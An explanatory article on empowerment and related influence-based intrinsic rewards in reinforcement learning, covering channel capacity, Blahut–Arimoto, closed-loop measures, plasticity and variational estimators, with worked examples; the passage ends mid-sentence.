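# Learning without rewards by maximising an agent's influence over its environment

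## What does it mean to learn by seeking influence instead of reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Usually a person designs this signal for a particular task, such as winning a game or stacking blocks. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also trained agents on intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes from its own experience and which aren't tied to a task. An influence objective is an intrinsic reward that increases with the effect of the agent's choices on later states or observations. The best-known influence objective is based on empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent could send through its actions to its later observations.

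### The learning loop, with and without a task

Interaction runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation, which may show the whole state or only part of it (one camera view, say), and picks an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The rule by which the agent picks actions from observations is its policy, $\pi$. In ordinary reinforcement learning each step also brings a reward $r_t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

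$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

Learning from rewards works badly when they are rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the exit, where an agent acting at random gets almost no guidance until it happens to reach it. A common remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the task's own (extrinsic) reward, $r_t=r_t^{e}+\beta r_t^{i}$, where $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

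Reward-free learning drops the extrinsic term, so the agent first interacts with its environment using intrinsic reward alone. In some experiments, researchers then introduce a task with an extrinsic reward and test whether the first phase helps the agent earn it. In others, they set no task and study the agent's behaviour itself.

A designer still has to write the formula for the intrinsic reward, but doesn't have to write a separate goal for each maze or robot. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) divides the environment into an external part, which supplies the observations, and an internal part, which computes the reward and belongs to the agent's own decision-making system.

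Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, explain why an agent might seek influence before anyone has given it a task. They use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People decide this without simulating their whole future lives with and without it. The survey's explanation is that people prefer to be prepared, since, other things being equal, it is better to be where one's actions can make the most difference. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that seeking such states also helps an artificial agent with a range of later goals. They also note that an agent that maximises its influence won't go to a state that offers few options, even if a task requires it.

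### Bits, channels and a light switch

The measure of influence comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is on 90% of the time the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it is always on, to zero. Conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

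$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Let $X$ be the position of a light switch and $Y$ the state of the lamp, and suppose that someone sets the switch by tossing a coin. If the switch always works, the lamp has 1 bit of entropy and none of it remains once the position is clear, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose that 10% of the time the lamp ends up in the opposite state. It is still on half the time overall, so $H(Y)$ is still 1. But a person who knows the switch position remains unsure of the lamp, to the extent of

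$$H(0.1)=-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

which leaves $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. A fault one time in ten costs nearly half the information. At a 50% failure rate nothing is left. At 100% the full bit is back, because a lamp that reliably does the opposite is just as controllable as one with correct wiring.

The same number comes out of another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ lies from a distribution $Q$:

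$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the faulty switch, the four combinations of switch and lamp have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the switch and lamp were independent, each combination would have probability 0.25. The divergence is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2\approx 0.53$ bits, as before.

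So far the coin toss has been doing some quiet work. Mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring: a perfect switch that nobody touches carries 0 bits, and one that is up 90% of the time carries 0.47. To get a property of the wiring alone, information theory takes the best possible use. A channel is a rule $p(y\mid x)$ that gives the probability of each output for each input, and its capacity is

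$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

For the switch that errs in both directions, the capacity is 0.53 bits, reached by choosing "on" and "off" equally often. If the lamp instead stays dark in 10% of attempts to light it but never lights by mistake, the capacity is 0.76 bits, reached by choosing "off" slightly more often than "on" (about 54% to 46%).

Capacity is also the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with as few errors as desired, by spreading a message over many uses of the channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies in the limit of repeated uses. An agent that chooses only once still has a well-defined capacity, but the guarantee doesn't cover its single attempt.

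### The agent's world as a channel

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed treating an agent's situation as a communication channel. The agent's actuators, the parts through which it acts, are the sender, and its sensors, some steps later, are the receiver. Everything in between, including the agent's body and any objects it can move, carries the signal. This is a channel because the world fixes a probability for each later observation given each course of action, and a channel requires nothing more. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the channel's capacity as the information an agent can send to its future self.

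Capacity measures an agent's control better than a count of its available actions, because it treats actions with the same effect as one and gives less weight to unreliable actions. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent has no control if it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. An agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has two options.

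Capacity also deals with a problem of cause and effect. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable drives the other. Someone who switches on a lamp every day at dusk creates a lot of mutual information between the switch and the sky, but has no influence over the sky. Computing influence therefore requires actions chosen independently of whatever else is going on. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, to see what the body could do in principle.

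The choice of receiver matters too. Another paper that the three published in 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, they'll never know that they have this control. The paper therefore counts an agent's effects only as the agent itself perceives them. This has a real advantage, since the agent needs no outside view of the world to compute its influence. It also has a cost. A cleaning robot that floods the flat below loses nothing under such an objective, so long as the water doesn't reach its sensors or reduce what it can do next. (Later papers often speak of influence over states, which comes to the same thing when the sensors show everything.)

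### Influence, surprise and novelty

Influence is one of the later intrinsic rewards. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error, the gap between what its model of the world predicts and what happens. In the same year he proposed instead rewarding the reduction in that error, which is now usually called learning progress. Information gain, which is closely related to learning progress, is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about its model after an observation and its beliefs before. Novelty rewards favour states that the agent has seldom visited, and so increase the entropy of the states it visits, $H(S)$.

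Two objects show how these rewards differ from influence. One is a screen of random noise, which the agent can watch but not affect. The other is a lamp with 16 settings, each of which the agent can select with a separate action.

| Intrinsic reward | Noise screen | Lamp at first | Lamp once familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High, permanently | High | Near zero |
| Learning progress | Near zero on average | High | Near zero |
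| Information gain about the model | Near zero once the model treats the screen as noise | High | Near zero |
| Novelty | High, if every pattern counts as a new state | High | Low |
| Influence | Zero | Up to 4 bits, as the agent learns which action does what | 4 bits, permanently |

The entries for influence follow from writing mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, given the present state $s$, as a difference:

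$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

Suppose the screen shows one of a million equally likely patterns at each step. Both terms are then about 20 bits, and they cancel. With the lamp, an agent that uses all 16 settings equally gets $\log_2 16=4$ bits from the first term, and the second is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) presents this formula alongside the one for prediction error. A prediction-error reward favours the uncertainty that remains after the agent has acted, $H(S'\mid A,s)$, while an influence objective subtracts it.

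The noise screen is a well-known trap called the "noisy TV". *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) explains that an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching it because training cannot reduce the error on pure noise, so the reward never fades. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a maze with a TV that changed channels at random when the agent took an action. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The same study notes that the trap can occur without true randomness, because a poor model or a partial view can make an orderly world look just as unpredictable.

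Some fixes for the noisy TV problem keep curiosity as the objective. One is to reward learning progress, since there is nothing to learn from noise, though Bhaskara and Wang object that a single before-and-after comparison gives a very noisy estimate of progress. Another is to predict only the features of the scene that help infer the agent's own action, which brings curiosity closer to influence. The TV also slowed an agent with features of this kind in the 2018 maze experiment, so Belikov seems too generous in calling this an easy workaround. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the weakness in terms of giving the agent a remote control, which makes the noise depend on its actions and so pass the filter. The remote control can affect an influence objective too, because if the picture changes only when the agent presses the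 button, the screen reveals whether it pressed. But a choice between two actions can carry at most 1 bit of information, however many channels the TV has, while surprise grows with every channel added.

In the table, information gain means what the agent learns about its model. Belikov calculates that an agent rewarded instead for information about the current state of the world would receive about 2.6 bits every time it threw a fair die, no matter how many times it had already thrown it.

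Influence does worse than curiosity in the case of the lamp. A curious agent gets bored with it and moves on, whereas an agent that seeks influence has no reason to leave unless it can find more influence elsewhere. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy", likens it to people hooked on computer games, and doubts that any change to the agent alone will fix it. As a remedy, the article proposes a world in which energy runs out, but the experiments are still only planned. Salge and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2013 that empowerment is not designed for exploring. It picks out preferred states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, so it complements curiosity more than it competes with it.

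In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) argue that agents can often control an environment well without understanding much of it, and that pursuing understanding for its own sake could distract an agent and reduce the control it achieves. But they also accept that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn to use it, and that the agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning. Doing so takes some exploration, which a reward computed from present abilities only weakly encourages.

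### From 2005 to 2026

The 2005 papers were about organisms as much as machines. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single utility function that could stand in for many specific ones, such as the sugar around a bacterium or the money in a bank account. They drew on the board game Othello, where having more moves available is a good sign whatever the position, and summarised their idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". For the next decade, most work on the idea used worlds small enough for a computer to enumerate every outcome. In 2013, Salge and colleagues could point to only one basic demonstration on a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog.

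In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende introduced deep learning by replacing the enumeration with neural networks that estimate influence directly from pixels. A year later, Gregor and colleagues moved from sequences of actions to behaviours that react to what happens along the way, and trained a set of them to end in distinguishable places. This started skill discovery, which became the main use of influence objectives in deep reinforcement learning.

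It also changed what researchers were maximising. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, explain the difference with a hiker, who can climb to a peak from which many trails lead down and stay there, or can walk down the various trails. The 2005 definition measures how much influence a place would allow (potential empowerment). Skill discovery trains a particular set of behaviours, like the hiker's walks, to maximise the influence they actually exert (effective empowerment). Ji and colleagues know of no earlier work that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous worlds.

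Interest in empowerment itself has revived in the past two years. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it as a training signal before the agent is given any task. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends it to groups, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control, and *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) applies it to learning representations. In October 2026 Ji and colleagues proved that states with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of what an agent can reach, which people had suspected since the maze experiments of 2005. A month later *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* applied the measure to people, scoring how much influence a human has in a world shared with a robot.

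## How is an agent's influence measured in bits?

Suppose that an agent in state $s$ carries out $n$ actions, $A_1$ to $A_n$, and the world ends up in state $S_n$. The definition that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 gives $s$ a score, its $n$-step empowerment. The score is the capacity of the channel from the whole action sequence to the final state:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

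The number $n$ is the horizon. The maximum runs over every way of choosing among the sequences at random. The agent picks its sequence at the start and sticks to it, so each sequence works like one large action, and an agent with five actions and a horizon of 2 has a channel with 25 inputs. (The state stands in here for what the agent's sensors show.)

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Nothing about $S_n$ remains uncertain once the sequence is known, so $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)=0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S_n)$. That entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely. As Salge and colleagues show, empowerment then reduces to a count:

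$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of states the agent can be in after $n$ steps.

For example, an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays in place.

| Horizon | Open floor | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 5 cells, $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits | 3 cells, $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits |
| Two steps | 13 cells, $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits | 6 cells, $\log_2 6=2.58$ bits |

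The corner scores lower because two of the four moves hit a wall, which has the same effect as staying. On the open floor, the 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells because some sequences end in the same cell, such as north-then-east and east-then-north.

An agent that picks among the 25 sequences with equal probability sends 3.54 bits, less than the full 3.70, because it ends up in some cells more often than others. For example, five of the sequences return it to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells due north. To reach capacity, it has to favour the sequences that lead to rarely reached cells until every cell is equally likely.

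Klyubin and colleagues scored every cell of a $10\times10$ maze in this way, using a horizon of five steps. The scores ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst positions and 46 from the best. On a floor without walls, it could reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

### When actions are unreliable

Counting the reachable states no longer works when actions have random outcomes. Suppose action A always leads to state 1, while action B leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chance. The agent can reach two states, but it can't reliably bring about state 2.

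If the agent chooses A and B equally often, state 2 comes up a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is $H(0.25)=0.811$ bits. An observer who knows the action still has 1 bit of uncertainty when the action is B and none when it is A, an average of 0.5 bits. The agent therefore sends $0.811-0.5=0.311$ bits.

The agent can do slightly better by using the noisy action, B, less often. If it chooses B with probability $q$, it sends $H(q/2)-q$ bits. The maximum, 0.322 bits at $q=0.4$, is the state's empowerment.

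A formula like this is rarely available for more than a few actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts from any distribution that gives every action some probability and repeats two calculations. It first works out how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, as a KL divergence:

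$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'\mid s,b)}$$

Then it shifts probability towards the actions with more distinctive outcomes:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{d(b)}}$$

(With natural logarithms, $e$ replaces 2 in the second formula.) In the example, a uniform start gives the average outcome probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Action A therefore gets $d(A)=\log_2(1/0.75)=0.415$, and B gets

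$$d(B)=0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}=0.208$$

The weights are $2^{0.415}=1.333$ and $2^{0.208}=1.155$, so the new probability of B is $1.155/(1.333+1.155)=0.464$. Further rounds bring it down to 0.4.

| Round | Probability of B | $d(A)$ | $d(B)$ | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After two updates | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
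| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The number of bits sent is the average of $d(a)$ over the agent's choices of action $a$. The capacity lies between this average and the largest $d(a)$, so a programmer can stop the computation when the two are close enough. At the optimum, every action the agent uses has the same $d(a)$.

The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million sequences. In larger worlds, researchers use neural networks to estimate the information instead.

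All of this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. If a lamp's switch works normally in half of all houses and in reverse in the other half, an agent that knows which kind of house it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know has none, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. Salge and colleagues, crediting Philippe Capdepuy, state the general rule that average empowerment is lowest for an agent with no information about its state, highest for one that knows its state exactly, and in between for one that can recognise only a rough context.

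### What the agent senses and how far ahead it counts

The same world can get quite different scores depending on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of an open grid and computed five-step empowerment for four versions of the agent. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, cells near the box scored highest, because different paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When it could push the box but not sense it, every cell scored the same, because the agent could still bring about as many states of the world but couldn't tell them apart. An immovable box lowered the scores of nearby cells by blocking the agent's path, and it lowered them by the same amount whether or not the agent could sense it.

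Klyubin and colleagues also used simulated evolution to choose the sensors that gave an agent the most empowerment. The agent lived on an infinite grid with a chemical marker that thinned out with distance from a central point. Close to the centre, the evolved sensors gave the agent's position in two dimensions, while far away they gave only a heading. When the researchers evolved the actuators instead, many different arrangements did equally well. Salge and colleagues report their explanation that an agent is free to choose its actions but has to take information from the world in whatever form it comes.

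The horizon matters just as much. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a $3\times3$ room scores the same 2.32 bits as an agent in an open field, because the walls don't block any of its moves. With two steps, it can reach 9 cells in the room, or 3.17 bits, compared with 13 cells in the field. A box beyond the horizon has no effect on the score.

A long horizon can make the measure useless. In the $10\times10$ maze, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100=6.64$ bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The same thing happens if the sensors record every past action, because all $5^n$ sequences of $n$ actions then look different and every cell scores $n\log_2 5$ bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they must take on limited human forms to do anything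 interesting.

They also describe the measure as independent of any task, apart from "minor niche-dependent parameters". The box experiment suggests that these parameters aren't so minor. The agent has a reason to approach the box only if the designer gives it a box sensor, so the designer still determines much of what the agent will seek, even without writing a goal.

### A score for a state, not a plan of action

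An agent that maximises empowerment takes the action that leads to the neighbouring state with the highest score. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish this action from the probing actions used to calculate each state's score, which are hypothetical and which the agent never carries out. The agent therefore does not act according to the distribution that achieves the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* calls the maximising behaviour "a device for scoring the state".

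A $5\times5$ grid with a horizon of two steps shows the difference. The corner scores 2.58 bits. An agent that starts there and always moves to the best neighbouring cell passes through cells scoring 3.00, 3.46 and 3.58 bits and reaches the centre, which scores 3.70, on its fourth move. It stays there because every other cell scores less. The distribution behind the centre's score would take it to 13 cells equally often, but the agent never uses that distribution. It now sends no information, because an observer could predict its every action.

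Capdepuy's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, had already distinguished potential empowerment from the information that an agent's real behaviour sends. Capdepuy called the latter actualized empowerment, and Ji and colleagues call it effective empowerment. The agent at the centre of the grid has 3.70 bits of potential empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment.

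To define the effective kind, Ji and colleagues use a set of skills. The agent draws a code $Z$ at random, and the code selects one behaviour, which may react to what happens. Effective empowerment is then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that turns codes into behaviour and $S_+$ is a later state. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any such policy can reach from $s$.

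The definition of $S_+$ replaces the fixed horizon with a random one. The process stops after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead influence counts. With $\gamma=0.9$, the process runs for nine steps on average.

The codes are always equally likely, but Ji and colleagues prove that this still allows an optimum like the one with B at 0.4, because the policy can assign more codes to one behaviour than to another. If the code is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can choose B whenever the number is below 0.4.

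The two quantities are therefore closely linked, but maximising them leads to different behaviour. A well-trained set of skills gives an estimate of how much influence a state offers, but *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) stresses that the skills themselves are not policies for maximising potential empowerment. To maximise it, an agent has to use the estimate as a reward and go to states where it is high. Ji and colleagues define such an agent as one that maximises the discounted total of potential empowerment over time. This is less short-sighted than always moving to the best neighbouring state, which can leave an agent stuck at a local maximum.

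### Reacting on the way

The 2005 definition is open loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed loop, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed.

Suppose an agent can switch a lamp on or off in its second step. After the first step, the switch is randomly set to work normally or in reverse, and a sign briefly shows which. If the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever sequence it chooses, so the open-loop measure is 0 bits. An agent that reads the sign can produce either result every time, so it has 1 bit of influence over the lamp's final state.

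Letting the agent react creates a new problem, because information now flows both ways. Suppose a light flickers at random and an agent copies each flicker with its next action. Over three steps, two of its actions repeat what the light has just done, so the mutual information between the actions and the flickers is 2 bits, even though the agent has no effect on the light.

James Massey's directed information, from 1990, separates the two directions. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states had already revealed:

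$$I(A_{1:n}\to S_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,S_i\mid S_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions. For the copying agent, the directed information from actions to states is zero. By a conservation law, the total mutual information equals this quantity plus the directed information from states back to actions, so the second term is the full 2 bits.

Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over all the ways an agent could react. The sum includes every state on the way, so the receiver is no longer only the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that in a deterministic world the result is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, not of end states. On the open floor all 25 two-step paths are different, so the score rises from 3.70 to 4.64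 bits even though feedback doesn't help there.

Tiomkin and colleagues keep the final state as the receiver. Their measure, process empowerment, is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{PR}}_n(s)=\max_{\pi} I(S_n;\,A_{1:n},S_{1:n-1}\mid s)$$

where the maximum runs over policies that may react at every step. Without noise, the intermediate states follow from the actions, and process empowerment equals the open-loop value. With noise, the intermediate states count as part of the input along with the actions, so the score includes some influence that belongs to chance. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge this. They accept it because the formula allows an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves one policy for each time step and repeats until the policies settle. They know of no equally convenient algorithm for a version that counts the actions alone.

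Suppose a coin lands at random after the agent's first step and then stays as it fell, whatever the agent does. The intermediate state predicts the final one perfectly, so two-step process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent has no influence.

| Measure | Two steps on open floor | Lamp with a sign | Coin beyond the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment | 3.70 bits | 0 | 0 |
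| Directed information | 4.64 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 3.70 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Capacity over skills, final state only | 3.70 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

The skill-based version gives the most sensible answer in all three cases. The agent draws its code before anything happens, so the code can't contain information about the coin, and the skill the code selects can still respond to the sign.

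In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that closing the loop would make little difference in most situations and would take much more computation. Tiomkin and colleagues then looked for situations where it does matter (Salge and Polani worked on both papers). In their "Windy Bridge" world, a narrow bridge with water on both sides leads from a small area to a large open one. At each step, the wind has a set probability of moving the agent to a random neighbouring cell. An agent that falls into the water can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment drops to zero.

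Open-loop scores fell towards the middle of the bridge and rose again only after it, because the wind makes most fixed action sequences end in the water. An agent that seeks higher open-loop scores would therefore stay on the cramped side. Process empowerment rose steadily all the way across. The two measures were equal without wind, and the gap between them grew as the wind got stronger. Some of the gap must come from counting intermediate states, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of reacting to the wind.

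Tiomkin and colleagues also tested how the agent moves in a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. They combined a crude planner that always pushed the agent to the right with steps towards higher empowerment over a short horizon. Without noise, both the open-loop and process measures guided the agent round the obstacle. Once the chance of a random displacement reached 20%, only the process measure did. This is better evidence than the gap in scores because it shows a difference in where the agent ends up.

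### The influence of the world on the agent

Directed information covers two sequences of equal length that both begin at the start of time. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend it to any two stretches of time, so that one can ask, for example, how much the actions in steps 10 to 20 affect the observations in steps 15 to 40. For actions from step $a$ to $b$ and observations from step $c$ to $d$, their generalised directed information is

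$$I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(A_{a:\min(b,i)};\,O_i\mid A_{1:a-1},O_{1:i-1}\big)$$

The terms after the bar remove the effect of earlier events that might influence both sides. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over a set of possible agents. If the set contains only one agent, the result is that agent's effective empowerment.

Abel and colleagues state that their definition includes both earlier ones as special cases. This is true of Capdepuy's definition. For the 2005 definition, their proof uses all the observations along the way, whereas the original definition uses only the last. On the open floor, using all the observations again gives 4.64 bits, and using only the last gives 3.70.

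The same formula with actions and observations exchanged measures how much the environment affects the agent's actions, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed sequence of actions has no plasticity. Since an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, the two are mathematically interchangeable, and an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, and the more her play can affect Bob's.

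This leads to a trade-off. By the conservation law, the influence in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between actions and observations, and that can't exceed the entropy of either. Over the same $n$ steps, an agent's empowerment $\mathfrak{E}$ and plasticity $\mathfrak{P}$ therefore satisfy

$$\mathfrak{E}+\mathfrak{P}\le n\,\min(\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2|\mathcal{O}|)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The printed theorem uses $b-a$ for the length of a window, which is one step too few if both end points count. Over a single step it would allow no influence at all.) An agent that uses the whole limit for control has no room left to respond to anything.

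Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything from the light. In the rooms in between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

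The limit applies to what a particular agent does over a particular period, so it restricts effective empowerment but not the potential empowerment of the agent's position. An agent can also alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic world, however closely the agent watches and responds, because its past actions already determine everything it sees. They suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

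In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) trained agents to maximise plasticity alone. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. It had learned to take one fixed action in each state, so its actions carried no information beyond what the state already supplied. In a larger world, the agent could choose between a room where it moved freely and a room where every action sent it to a random cell. It chose the random room, much as an agent that seeks surprise stays in front of a noisy TV.

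## How can influence be estimated when the world is too large to enumerate?

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires outcome probabilities that an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know, and there are usually too many to enumerate even if it did. Mohamed and Rezende say the algorithm takes about $N^K S^2$ operations for $N$ actions, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ states. Five actions over five steps make only 3,125 sequences, but if the agent sees the world as a $20\times20$ image of black and white pixels, there are $2^{400}$ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

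### Guessing the action from its outcome

If an agent has influence, an observer who sees the outcome can tell something about what the agent did. Mutual information can take this form too:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$$

$A$ can be a single action or a whole sequence. The first term is easy to estimate, because the agent chooses its own actions and knows how likely each one was. The second depends on $p(a\mid s',s)$, the true probability of each action given the outcome, which in turn depends on the unknown workings of the world.

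In 2003, David Barber and Felix Agakov proposed replacing this probability with a learned guess, $q(a\mid s',s)$. The model that makes the guess is the decoder. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the second term into two parts:

$$H(A\mid S',s)=-\mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s',s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(a\mid s',s)\,\|\,q(a\mid s',s))\big]$$

Putting this back into the first formula gives

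$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s',s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only lower the total:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ \ge\ H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s',s)]$$

This is the variational lower bound. It is exact when the decoder gives the true probability of each action after every outcome that occurs. Otherwise it is too low by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's.

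The agent only has to act, observe the outcome and record the probability the decoder gave to the action it took, so it never has to calculate the probability of an outcome.

Take the earlier example in which action A always leads to state 1, while action B leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chance. If the agent chooses B 40% of the time, $H(A)$ is 0.971 bits and the true mutual information is 0.322 bits. Four decoders give these bounds:

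| Probability of A after state 1 | Probability of A after state 2 | Average $\log_2 q$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1.000 | −0.029 bits |
| 50% | 0% | −0.800 | 0.171 bits |
| 99% | 0% | −1.337 | −0.367 bits |
| 75% (correct) | 0% (correct) | −0.649 | 0.322 bits |

The decoder that assigns 99% probability does worse than one that always assigns 50%, because a quarter of the visits to state 1 come from B and each one adds 6.6 bits to its log loss. A negative bound is still valid but useless, since mutual information is never below zero.

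One could also learn to predict the outcome from the action, but Belikov explains why this is usually harder. In a grid world, only one move leads from one cell to the next, while a central cell has four possible successors. A simple model that predicts a single average outcome would place it somewhere between those four cells.

### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

Mohamed and Rezende train the decoder on the agent's past experience. Each example consists of a starting state, a sequence of actions and the final state. The decoder takes the two states as input and predicts the actions one at a time, each given the ones before it. This is ordinary supervised learning. The number of outputs grows with the length of the sequence instead of with the number of possible sequences.

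The next step is to find the best source, meaning the distribution $\omega(a\mid s)$ from which the agent draws its sequences. For a fixed decoder, the answer is

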